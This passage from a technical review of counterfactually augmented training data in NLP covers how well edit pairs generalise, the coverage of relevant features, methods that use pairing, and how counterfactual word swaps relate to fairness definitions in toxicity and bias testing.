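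Pretraining may matter as well. On revised film reviews, BERT lost 5 points while the Bi-LSTM lost 24, perhaps because BERT's pretraining text had already broken the link between horror and bad films. But on inference, BERT's accuracy still fell from 72.2% on original pairs to 39.7% on pairs with a revised premise. In the balanced tests of 2020, BERT also gained as much from pairs as the simpler models did. The experiments can't separate the two explanations, because the sentiment tests on new sources used BERT and older models, while the corresponding inference tests used RoBERTa.

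### Comparisons on newer models

BERT and RoBERTa were strong models in 2019 and 2020 but are now far behind. Some studies of newer models compare pairs with the same amount of ordinary data, but language models wrote the edits, and the models tested are small.

Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*, studied distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". They asked GPT-4o to change each text slightly so that its label would flip, and kept the edit if the teacher's prediction also flipped. One student learned from k original texts and the other from k/2 originals and their k/2 edits. The table shows the second student's advantage in accuracy, in percentage points, when standard distillation was used to train a small version of DeBERTa-v3, a successor to BERT.

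| Task | k = 8 | k = 64 | k = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 8.7 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| IMDb reviews | 12.1 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Film review snippets | 10.2 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 2.6 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Tweets | 4.9 | 6.4 | −1.8 |
| Grammatical or not | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

Edits helped a lot when there was very little data, although results at eight examples also varied by several points between runs. By 512 examples, the advantage had disappeared on four of the six tasks. With Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba, the student again kept a gain on grammar at 512 examples (75.7% against 73.2%) but did slightly worse on Yelp.

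Two features of this experiment limit what it shows about human-written pairs. All the tests were in-domain, so they did not measure the out-of-domain benefit that CAD is supposed to bring. The student also learned from the teacher's probabilities as well as from labels, whereas a human editor supplies only the label. When Hamman and colleagues removed the probabilities, the gains shrank considerably.

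*COFFEQA* (Kehelella and Dutta, 2026) did test on new sources. Its edits replace the answer inside a passage, such as one place name with another, so that the same question has a different correct answer. With equal budgets of 16 to 256 examples, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student improved its average F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 66.2 to 67.7 on familiar question sets and from 57.1 to 57.8 on unfamiliar ones. These gains are small, and the control was weak. The competing student was trained on the originals the teacher was least certain about, and Kehelella and Dutta show that such examples make poor training data. A random sample of originals might have worked just as well as the edits.

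Many recent studies have no size-matched control. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) compares a BERT model trained on 500 examples with one trained on the same 500 plus their edited versions. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) also doubles the training set on only one side of the comparison. *Macro* (2026) reports that ordinary training had already delivered most of the possible improvement, and that adding edits from a weaker method lowered accuracy. In *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), adding edits raised accuracy from 62.8% to 74.6% on edited tests but only from 87.2% to 88.4% on ordinary tests, much the same pattern as in 2019.

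The recent experiment closest to value judgments also fails to separate the effect of pairs from that of more data. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, to judge whether an answer meets a criterion, such as containing nothing criminal. For each labelled answer, a language model wrote a counterpart that deserved the opposite verdict, and the judge was also trained to pick the acceptable answer from each pair. The average score over six criteria rose from 87.9 to 90.4. For criminality it rose from 89.4 to 91.3, and for harmful content from 88.6 to 89.6, which is within the variation between runs. But the extra task nearly doubled the training data, from 1,232 to 2,398 examples for criminality. Zangooei and colleagues did not train a judge on about 1,200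 additional labelled answers instead, which would settle whether the pairs helped more than the same amount of ordinary data.

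## Coverage: the relevant features that no editor changed

A model trained on pairs learns to ignore whatever the editors left unchanged. This is useful when the unchanged part is a film's genre, but editors told to change little also leave relevant parts of a text unchanged. This is Joshi and He's main objection to CAD, and they illustrate it with an inference example. The premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is that the two children near the lady are eating something. An editor turns this into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking", but changing "two" to "three" would have worked just as well.

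After the first edit, "two" appears once under "follows" and once under "contradicts", as do "lady" and "near". A model that counts words gives "two" no weight, so its prediction will not change when a later hypothesis says "three" children instead of "two". Coverage, the share of relevant features that a dataset's edits change, is low in this small dataset.

### How much coverage is enough in the linear model

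The linear model can show the harm from low coverage if we split the relevant feature into R1, which the editor changes, and R2, which the editor leaves alone. In positive texts, R1 averages √a, R2 averages √(1−a) and the spurious feature S averages 1. In negative texts, the averages have the opposite sign. Each feature has independent noise of variance 1. The squared averages of R1 and R2 add up to 1, so a is the share of the squared relevant signal that the edits cover.

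The editor moves R1 to the average of the opposite class. In the edited texts R2 and S still match the old label, so across originals and edited texts together neither is correlated with the label. Least squares gives these weights:

| Model | R1 | R2 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on originals | √a / 3 | √(1−a) / 3 | 1/3 |
| Trained on pairs | √a / (1+a) | 0 | 0 |
| Ideal | √a / 2 | √(1−a) / 2 | 0 |

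Joshi and He measure error as the average squared difference between a model's output and the ideal model's output, on new data where S is unrelated to the label. A model trained on originals has an error of 1/6. For a model trained on pairs, a direct calculation gives

error = (1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

The same weights also determine how often each model picks the right label on the new data.

| Training data | Error | Accuracy |
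|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 1/6 | 76% |
| Pairs, a = 0.2 | 1/3 | 67% |
| Pairs, a = 0.5 | 1/6 | 76% |
| Pairs, a = 0.8 | 1/18 | 81% |
| Pairs, a = 1 | 0 | 84% |

Pairs therefore help if they cover more than half of the relevant signal and do harm if they cover less. Joshi and He put the break-even point higher, at about 0.767, because their appendix treats R1 and R2 as uncorrelated in the new data. But the two features are correlated because both follow the label, and including the term this omits gives the formula above and a break-even point of 0.5.

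A separate derivation supports the lower figure. In *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) call the problem "myopia" and compare the direction of each model's weights with the ideal direction. Their formula also gives 0.5 when the relevant and spurious features are equally strong.

In general, the break-even point is 1/(1+s), where s is the squared strength of the spurious feature relative to the relevant ones. If s is 1/4, the edits must cover 80% of the relevant signal before they help, but if s is 3, covering 25% is enough. Low coverage also does less harm if the shortcut reverses in the new data. A model trained on originals then scores 50%, while one trained on the pairs still scores 67% at a = 0.2. Nobody can measure a for real texts, so this theoretical model can be used to explain why results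 might differ between tasks, but not to predict them. Fan and colleagues suggest that sentiment has few relevant features and inference has many, which would fit the better results for sentiment.

### Training on one kind of edit

Joshi and He could not list the relevant features of real sentences, so they used the grammatical form of an edit as a stand-in. They sorted the edits that Kaushik and colleagues had collected for inference into six types:

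- negation, which adds or removes a word like "not";
- quantifier, such as "many children" to "three children";
- lexical, which swaps words for others of the same part of speech, such as "swimming" for "running";
- insertion, such as adding "tall" before "man";
- deletion;
- phrase replacement, such as "saw" to "had just met".

Three types had enough examples for training. For each, Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and their 700 edited versions, then tested it on pairs of every type. They trained a comparison model on 1,400 ordinary examples. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

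| Training data | Lexical | Insertion | Phrase | Quantifier | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Lexical pairs | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertion pairs | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase pairs | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Insertion pairs show the predicted pattern most clearly. Training on them raised accuracy on other insertions to 79.3% but lowered it on negation to 55.0%, 14 points below the accuracy from training on ordinary data. The negation test has only 80 examples, so the gap is about 11 answers.

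The general claim looks weaker in the paper's appendix, where Joshi and He repeated the experiment with several samples of the data. Insertion pairs still did worse than ordinary examples on negation, by nine points, and on three other types by smaller margins. But lexical pairs and phrase pairs now beat the average ordinary sample on all six types. When edits made up a tenth of 7,000 training examples, the model trained on insertions matched the model trained on ordinary examples on negation, at 77.3%. So the harm depends on which edits a dataset contains and what share of it they make up.

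The same method also gave mixed results on the BoolQ questions. Lexical edits raised accuracy on phrase replacements from 69.0% to 80.8%, while negation edits lowered accuracy on lexical changes from 65.8% to 63.2%. The grammatical type of an edit is a rough guide to the relevant feature it changes. Changing "eating" to "drinking" and "lady" to "man" are both lexical edits, but a model can learn one distinction without the other.

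Joshi and He tested the effect of variety directly by keeping the training set at 1,400 inference examples and varying the number of edit types in it. They began with insertions and added one type at a time. Accuracy on MNLI rose with the number of types. Because the amount of data stayed the same, this is their best evidence that coverage matters for new sources.

Collecting more pairs does not solve the problem. Training on pairs gave better results on MNLI than training on ordinary SNLI data only up to about 2,000 examples, after which the ordinary data did better. Adding more edited BoolQ examples lowered performance on MultiRC. This is probably because later editors repeat the kinds of change that earlier ones made, whereas each new ordinary example can introduce a relevant feature that the dataset lacked.

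Better pretraining may also reduce the benefit. With the full inference set, BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI after training on pairs and 59.7% after training on ordinary data, but RoBERTa scored 70.0% and 73.8% respectively. Joshi and He think RoBERTa can already learn rare relevant features from ordinary examples. RoBERTa's gap may be partly chance, since *PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found no difference for RoBERTa on the main half of MNLI with equal amounts of the two kinds of data.

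### Cues that editors add

Editors who rely on a few habits also create new shortcuts. This is why negation words became a stronger sign of contradiction in the inference edits. Joshi and He found that this hurt the model on real sentences as well as on artificial tests. On MNLI examples whose hypothesis contains a negation but does not contradict the premise, accuracy was 55.7% after training on pairs and 63.3% after training on ordinary data. Qiu and colleagues saw a similar drop on a negation test, from 41.0% to 35.4% for BERT and from 52.5% to 45.8% for RoBERTa.

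The edits also strengthened a second cue, word overlap. In SNLI, a hypothesis tends to follow from its premise when more than 90% of its words also appear there, and this was true more often in the edited data. It is less clear whether this harmed the models. On HANS, a test set designed to defeat the overlap cue, models trained on either kind of data got fewer than 10% of the non-entailment examples right, so the test could hardly reveal a difference. On another overlap test, Qiu and colleagues found that training on pairs raised BERT's accuracy from 50.8% to 54.7%.

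Reviews have the same problem. Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022), in *CORE*, found that several words in the human-edited reviews predict the label unusually strongly. Fan and colleagues found that a RoBERTa model trained on edited reviews struggled with complicated sentences. For one that began "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style", a model trained on originals gave a 99% probability of praise, while the model trained on pairs leaned slightly towards criticism. They attribute this to editors mostly swapping opinion words and leaving sentence structure alone, so that the model learns to give less weight to words like "but". The five cases they print are hand-picked, but they show what low coverage would look like.

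### Getting more varied edits

The simplest remedy is to ask editors for variety, as Vidgen and colleagues did in their guidelines for hate speech. Editors may still need help thinking of different changes. Joshi and He suggest letting a language model fill gaps in different parts of a text and asking people to label the results.

Dixit and colleagues gave people 200 MNLI examples to edit, either alone or with related sentences that a search program had found. The edits written with these sentences shared far fewer word sequences with the originals (a similarity score of 0.09, against 0.31 without them) but also changed much more of the text (an edit distance of 0.77, against 0.48). Both figures compare an edit with its original, so they show that people strayed further from the text, not necessarily that they covered more relevant features.

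The main experiment in *CORE* used the language model GPT-3 as the editor. Dixit and colleagues trained a search program on human-edited pairs to find sentences with the opposite label. They then gave GPT-3 the words from those sentences, along with the instructions that Kaushik and colleagues had written for crowd workers. For the hypothesis "My taxes are $135", GPT-3 on its own inserted "not". Given words from a sentence about somebody who spent over $2,000 on a computer, it wrote "My taxes are probably over $135". With retrieval, the number of MNLI edits that changed a negation fell from 1,400 to 691.

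Dixit and colleagues added about 9,500 such edits to MNLI's training data and fine-tuned DeBERTa on the result. Its accuracy on HANS rose from 68.2% to 72.6%. Adding GPT-3's unaided edits, which were repetitive, lowered it to 64.4%. Adding a similar number of new examples that people had checked raised it to 70.9%, so the varied edits were only slightly better than good ordinary data.

For sentiment they compared 1,700 retrieved edits with the same number of human edits, each added to the original IMDb reviews.

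| Added to IMDb | Tweets | Film review snippets | Yelp | Human-edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.3 | 84.6 | 90.0 | 83.8 |
| Human edits | 75.8 | 88.2 | 91.3 | 88.5 |
| GPT-3 edits | 75.9 | 88.4 | 92.3 | 86.2 |
| GPT-3 edits with retrieval | 78.1 | 90.8 | 92.0 | 86.4 |

The retrieved edits did better than human edits on all three new sources, even though 41% of a checked sample had the wrong label. Some faulty edits may do little harm. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) shows that, in reviews with separate opinions on taste and smell, replacing the passage on taste with a comment on smell produces nonsense but is less damaging than reversing the opinion on taste. Variety may not explain the whole gain, because the search program drew on Amazon and Yelp reviews and so also brought in vocabulary from outside IMDb.

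Larger rewrites are another way to change more features at once. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, used GPT-2 to write new sentences with the opposite sentiment that still mentioned the original's topics, such as the film and its plot. They compared these rewrites with human edits in training sets of equal size. Both gave 91.9% accuracy on Amazon reviews, compared with 90.4% without edits. The rewrites were slightly better on Yelp (94.8% against 94.5%) and worse on tweets (78.7% against 80.3%). Only about half of the rewrites in a small sample had changed the sentiment.

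Moving further from the original helped only up to a point. Rewrites that stayed closer to it gave better results on Amazon and tweets than looser ones, and dropping the requirement to mention the same things worsened results on nearly every test. Adding more rewrites improved accuracy on expert-edited film reviews but not on Amazon, where the lack of improvement resembles the plateau Joshi and He found.

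More recent results also suggest that simple word swaps add little. In *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, lexicon-based edits slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary tests and raised it by 1.3 points on edited tests, far less than the full method did, which checks each edit. The experiment compares the quality of edits more than their variety, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from coverage.

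### Using the pairing itself

Ordinary training shuffles originals and edits together and treats each text as a separate example, while several other methods tell the model which texts belong together. In the linear model, this pairing information cannot restore a relevant feature that the editors missed. R2 and S both match the label in the originals, and neither changes in an edit. If they are equally strong, swapping their columns changes neither the data nor the pairing, so nothing in the data identifies R2 as the relevant one. Any real improvement must come from another source, such as what a network learned in pretraining.

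Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, use the direction of the edit. Texts enter the network as lists of numbers, so subtracting the original x from its edited version x′ gives a direction. The gradient g is the direction in which a small change to x would raise the model's output fastest. Their method adds a penalty for any angle between the two:

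penalty = 1 − g · (x′ − x) / (|g| |x′ − x|)

In small models, the penalty raised accuracy on tweets from 63.1% to 65.4% and on Yelp from 87.4% to 88.8%, compared with ordinary training on the same pairs. On MNLI, the edits had lowered accuracy from 46.0% to 42.4%, and the penalty raised it to 46.8%. With randomly matched texts, the sentiment model's accuracy fell to roughly chance on most tests, so the gain depended on the correct pairing. In the linear model, though, the gradient is the list of weights and the edit changes only R1, so the penalty would push the model further towards ignoring R2.

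Fan and colleagues note that originals still contain information about R2. In their linear analysis, a model that averages the weights of one trained on originals and one trained on pairs is more accurate than either. At a = 0.5, the best average gives the originals model a weight of one third and raises accuracy from 76% to 79%. The average recovers some use of R2 but also some reliance on the shortcut. Their practical method adds two penalties. One favours features whose link to the label is the same in originals and edits, and the other keeps the parts of a pair that are irrelevant to the prediction similar. The method raised RoBERTa's average accuracy on new sources from 91.6% to 93.0% for sentiment and from 71.0% to 72.7% for inference.

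*PairCFR* uses a contrastive loss, which rewards the model for representing texts with the same label similarly and texts with different labels differently. Each training batch includes a text, its edits, and unrelated texts with other labels. The model needs only the edited words to distinguish a text from its edit, but it can use many other features to distinguish that text from an unrelated one. Some of these features may be spurious, and the contrastive loss cannot separate them from the relevant ones.

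Qiu and colleagues tested all three methods under the same conditions. The table gives average accuracy in percent on four sentiment sources and five inference tests that differ from the training data. The ordinary sets contained as many texts as the paired ones. The second row shows the better of two contrastive methods for ordinary data.

| Training | BERT, sentiment | BERT, inference | RoBERTa, sentiment | RoBERTa, inference |
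|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 85.4 | 52.4 | 87.1 | 64.7 |
| Ordinary data, contrastive | 86.4 | 52.4 | 89.5 | 65.9 |
| Pairs | 86.3 | 52.7 | 87.7 | 63.8 |
| Pairs, gradient penalty | 86.6 | 54.2 | 88.2 | 65.1 |
| Pairs, Fan and colleagues | 86.3 | 54.8 | 89.0 | 64.7 |
| Pairs, *PairCFR* | 87.7 | 55.6 | 89.9 | 66.8 |

*PairCFR* scores highest in every column. With RoBERTa, however, ordinary data and a contrastive loss (second row) came within 0.4 points of it for sentiment and 0.9 for inference, so most of the improvement did not require edited texts. The pairs contributed more with BERT, particularly for inference. *PairCFR* also raised RoBERTa's score on the negation test from 45.8% to 55.2%, but putting each text in the same batch as its edits, without the contrastive loss, raised it to 54.4%.

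Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of edits per original. The language model T5 scored 65.2% on the main half of MNLI with one edit per original and 71.0% with four, compared with 69.5% when trained on 20,000 unedited examples. Four edits cover more ways of changing the label, but they also increased the training set from 3,300 to 8,300 examples, so the effect of coverage is hard to separate from the effect of size.

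Matton and colleagues avoid the coverage problem by editing the spurious feature instead, and only when the model is in use. Given a biography, for example, a second language model writes a version for each gender, and the method averages the classifier's predictions for these versions. In the linear model, this removes the influence of S while keeping R1 and R2 in their correct proportions, which gives the full 84%. Across two text classification tasks and six language models, the method often performed nearly as well as fine-tuning on data in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. But it requires someone to identify the shortcut first, whereas label-changing edits can cancel a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

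## Label-preserving pairs, invariance and fairness

Matton and colleagues edit the spurious feature when the model is in use, but label-preserving edits can also serve as training data. If an editor copies every text, gives S the opposite class's value in the copy and keeps the label, the linear model learns to ignore S and gives R1 and R2 their ideal weights. Someone must still decide that the feature should make no difference, and when the feature identifies a group of people, that decision is about fairness.

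### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the property that these edits test. Let Z be something that should not affect the verdict, and let X(z) be the text as it would read if Z had the value z and all else stayed fixed. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

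For example, a sentiment model should give "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food" the same score.

Most datasets contain only one version of each text, so nobody can check this equation on them directly. Veitch and colleagues work out how an invariant model would behave on ordinary data. This depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

In film reviews, the reviewer forms an opinion before writing the text. Let Z be the genre, and suppose viewers dislike more horror films than comedies. An invariant model will still judge more horror reviews negative, because more of them are negative. Its predictions should be unaffected by genre only among reviews with the same true label Y, so f(X) is independent of Z given Y.

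Now suppose a model predicts whether readers will vote a product review helpful, and Z is whether the review is favourable. Readers vote after reading, so the text causes the label. Favourable reviews may get more votes merely because some products attract both reviewers who write favourably and readers who vote generously. An invariant model uses only the parts of the text that sentiment doesn't affect. If those parts are also statistically independent of sentiment, as Veitch and colleagues assume, then f(X) is independent of Z, and the model predicts "helpful" equally often for favourable and unfavourable reviews. But if the link between Z and the label comes from how the texts were selected, and is purely spurious, the independence again holds only given the label.

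These signs are necessary but not sufficient for invariance. Veitch and colleagues tried to enforce them by penalising BERT for differences between its outputs for the two values of Z, either overall or within each label. In one experiment, they planted a false cue in Amazon clothing reviews by altering the words "the" and "a". Star ratings precede review texts, so the within-label penalty should work better. With that penalty, reversing the cue changed 1.4% of predicted labels, against 2.8% for the best model with the overall penalty. The wrong penalty can also make a shortcut worse. In a test on real sentiment words, where the label was a product category, the overall penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

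### What counts as fair

If Z is a protected attribute such as race or sex, counterfactual invariance amounts to counterfactual fairness. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision about a person fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Three other definitions compare whole groups:

- Demographic parity requires a model to give positive verdicts equally often in each group.
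- Equalized odds requires this only among cases with the same true label.
- Calibration requires a positive verdict to be correct equally often in each group.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier flags 90% of hateful comments and 10% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention.

| | About group A | About group B |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 100 | 100 |
| Hateful comments | 40 | 10 |
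| Hateful comments flagged | 36 | 9 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 6 | 9 |
| Share of all comments flagged | 42% | 18% |
| Share of flagged comments that are hateful | 86% | 50% |

The classifier satisfies equalized odds but not demographic parity or calibration. The table doesn't show whether it is counterfactually fair. To find out, we would have to swap the group's name in each of the 200 comments and check whether any verdict changes.

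Veitch and colleagues' two signs are demographic parity (predictions are independent of group) and equalized odds (predictions are independent of group given the label), so the causal structure determines which one follows from counterfactual fairness. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, extend this to three sources of bias. If race affects which crimes police report but not who commits them, a counterfactually fair model satisfies demographic parity. If wealth and disease both make a patient's lab test more likely to enter the data, the model satisfies equalized odds. If a bank has records only of people who chose it partly because of their finances and group, the model satisfies calibration.

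Inferring counterfactual fairness from demographic parity is riskier than the reverse. A classifier could flag the longer half of comments about one group and the shorter half of comments about another. It would satisfy demographic parity because it flags half of each set, but if the two sets have similar distributions of length, swapping the group's name would reverse every verdict. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) proves that parity implies counterfactual fairness only under strong causal assumptions. No experiment on people can fully test these assumptions, because nobody can observe the same person in both groups. With texts, both versions can be observed because an editor can write the second one.

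Hiding the protected attribute does not guarantee fairness either. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer who predicts accidents from a preference for red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, but so do members of one race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. To use invented numbers, suppose race A is 0 or 1 with equal probability, aggression U has variance 1, the preference is X = A + U, and accidents equal U. Least squares on X alone gives a weight of 0.8, so the insurer predicts 0.8 more accidents for a driver with A = 1 than for an equally aggressive driver with A = 0. If the insurer also uses race, the weights are 1 on X and −1 on A, and the two drivers get the same prediction.

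This example also shows that a counterfactual about a person can change more than a word swap does. Changing the driver's race also changes the driver's preference for red cars, because race affects that preference, while swapping a group's name in a comment changes only the name.

### Swap, hide or penalise

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, used word swaps to test and train toxicity classifiers. Their baseline model gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. They trained small neural networks on 160,000 Wikipedia comments and took a list of 50 identity terms from earlier research, of which they used 35 in training. They compared three remedies:

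- Hiding the term: replace every listed term with the same marker word, so that the model can tell that a comment mentions a group but not which one.
- Adding swapped copies: replace the term with another from the list, keep the label, and train on both versions.
- Penalising the difference: score each comment x and a swapped copy x′, and add the difference between the scores to the quantity that training minimises.

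The third method uses the formula

loss = ordinary loss + λ · |g(x) − g(x′)|

where g is the model's score before it becomes a probability, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Garg and colleagues then took short comments from another forum, swapped the terms, and measured the average change in the predicted probability of toxicity. A gap of zero means the choice of group did not affect the predictions.

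| Training | Harmless comments, training terms | Harmless comments, new terms | Toxic comments, training terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.241 |
| Term hidden | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.000 |
| Swapped copies added | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.155 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.165 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.010 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.004 |

Adding swapped copies, the method closest to CAD, helped least. On harmless sentences built from templates, it widened the gap from 0.180 to 0.226. Swapped copies reward the model for labelling each version correctly, whereas the penalty directly rewards equal scores. None of the methods generalized well to identity terms outside the training list.

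A model can give both sentences in a pair the same score and still be wrong. When a marker word replaced the identity term, the model gave "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" each a 61% probability of being toxic, because it had learned to treat the marker as a sign of toxicity. The model trained with the strongest penalty gave both sentences 14%.

Overall performance barely changed. Every method had a 96.2% to 96.4% chance of ranking a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. But on comments that mention a group, the methods that narrowed the gap recognised more harmless comments and missed more toxic ones. With λ = 5, the model made 83 errors on these comments that the baseline had not made, and corrected only 20 of the baseline's errors. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 comments were toxic because of the particular group they named, so the model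 was wrong to ignore the group in those cases, but this leaves about two thirds of the new errors unexplained.

The strong penalty also had mixed effects on equalized odds. The average difference between groups in the share of harmless comments recognised fell from 0.084 to 0.041, but the difference in the share of toxic comments caught rose from 0.082 to 0.112. The weak penalty (λ = 0.05) reduced both differences, to 0.058 and 0.078, but removed only about half of the gap on harmless comments.

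Garg and colleagues applied the penalty only to harmless comments so that it would not affect toxic ones. With λ = 1, the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because the model had learned nearly the same internal representation for every identity term and could no longer distinguish the groups even where the distinction mattered. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) found that training on swapped texts made models more consistent across groups on harmless sentences but less consistent on toxic ones, except for age, where they matched the baseline.

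### Rewriting people in text: PANDA

Swapping words from a list often produces bad sentences. Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, show an existing program turning "kiss her friends cheek" into "kiss him friends cheek", an error that can occur because "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his". Replacing "he" with "they" also requires changing the verb. A list that includes "white" can turn "a white shirt" into "an Asian shirt". Some earlier researchers therefore left "Black" and "white" off their lists, so their methods did not cover those groups.

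Qian and colleagues instead hired 524 crowd workers to build PANDA, a collection of 98,583 originals and rewrites. One worker marked the words that revealed gender, race or age. A second chose the group that each word referred to. A third received a marked word and a new group, and rewrote the passage with as few changes as possible. The third worker also had to update every reference to the same person, so "Queen Victoria" became "King Victor" and her pronouns changed too. About 70% of the rewrites changed gender.

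These editors had less freedom than people who reverse a film review. When several workers rewrote the same short sentence, 74% of their versions matched the most common one word for word. Even so, four experts who audited 300 pairs marked 26% as incomplete or incorrect and 45% as changing a fact about the world. Some rewrites were offensive, such as one that turned "white-trash" into a new slur against Black people, and the researchers removed 43 such examples.

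Qian and colleagues trained a rewriting model on PANDA and used it to alter RoBERTa's training text without changing the amount of text. They called the model trained on the altered text FairBERTa. For one test, the table gives the percentage of group comparisons in which a model assigns significantly different likelihoods to sentences that are identical except for the group they describe.

| Attribute | RoBERTa, 16 GB of text | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
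|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| Race | 27.3 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| Age | 42.9 | 38.9 | 36.4 | 41.7 |

The improvement was much smaller with more text, and for age it reversed. Other bias tests gave conflicting results, but accuracy did not fall. On six language tasks, the larger FairBERTa averaged 84.7 and the larger RoBERTa 84.3.

The researchers also applied the rewriting model to the training examples for those tasks. For the larger RoBERTa, the share of verdicts that changed when a test example was rewritten fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, while average task performance fell from 84.3 to 83.9. Some of the gain in consistency may come from familiarity with the rewriting model's style, since the same model rewrote both the training and the test examples.

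### When a swap changes the right answer

Garg and colleagues call a swap asymmetric if the two versions may deserve different verdicts. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult online, unlike "That's so straight." Harmless comments can be asymmetric too, since replacing "black" with "white" in "black power" produces a white supremacist slogan. A stereotype may also be harmful only when applied to the group it targets.

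Some labelling rules depend on which group a comment targets. Qian and colleagues point out that some definitions of hate speech cover only attacks on minoritised groups, so a hateful comment about women may no longer count as hate speech if it is rewritten to be about men. A model that gives both comments the same score would then be wrong about one of them.

In other cases the group is part of the claim. "John saw his uncle" does not follow from "John saw his aunt", but it does once a rewrite changes "aunt" to "uncle". *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the legal example of a shop that bans all headwear for its staff. Under US law, the shop may forbid a baseball cap but generally has to accommodate a hijab.

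Names cause a different problem. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), a study of hiring, acknowledges that a name can signal age, class and region as well as gender and race, so a different score after a name swap doesn't show which of these the model reacted to. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), which tests how language models rank the urgency of emergency patients, swaps the gender word and first name together. For the two models with the clearest tendency to underrate women's urgency, it adds versions of 9,346 cases that help separate the effect of the name from that of the gender word.

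Dialect is even harder to control for. A comment in African American English may reveal its writer's likely race without containing any identity term, so hiding or swapping listed terms doesn't help. Rewriting the comment in another dialect changes many words at once and may also change the tone.

### Who decides what is irrelevant?

Kohler-Hausmann (2019) objects to the whole approach in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, arguing that calling an act discriminatory both describes and condemns it, so showing that race caused a decision cannot alone establish discrimination. On this view, we also need an account of what the racial categories mean in society and a moral theory of what is fair in the setting. The dispute has legal consequences because, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann note in *What is perceived when race is perceived*, some US Supreme Court justices define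 one form of discrimination as an outcome caused by race.

In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) doubt that we can coherently change someone's race while keeping the rest of the person fixed. Anthis and Veitch illustrate the difficulty with Bob, an imaginary Black defendant. A White Bob might have White parents, but it is unclear whether he would have grown up in the same majority-Black neighbourhood or had the same education.

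Garg and colleagues reply that they change words in a text, not anybody's identity, and that a word swap is well defined. This answers most of the worry about Bob but not Kohler-Hausmann's objection. Replacing "gay" with "straight" is easy, but it doesn't establish whether the verdict should stay the same.

Silva, who helped develop counterfactual fairness, accepts that choosing the protected attributes is a value judgment. The definition takes that choice as an input, and he thinks no automated procedure should make it. Kasirzadeh and Smart also want these judgments stated openly, though they believe counterfactual tests can create more problems than they solve. Silva's position seems workable for training data if people decide for each kind of swap whether the verdict should change, but it fails if a program swaps every group term and copies the old label.

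### Swapped pairs in tests of language models

Many tests of language models still treat any difference between groups as unfair. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that a model could do well on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. They built eight new benchmarks of 2,000 questions each, in which the correct answer distinguishes between groups half of the time and treats them alike in the rest. They found that existing methods for reducing bias can make models worse at recognising differences that matter. Four of the new benchmarks depend on explicit values, such as the view that an assumption does more harm when it fits a stereotype, and users who don't share a benchmark's values can reject it.

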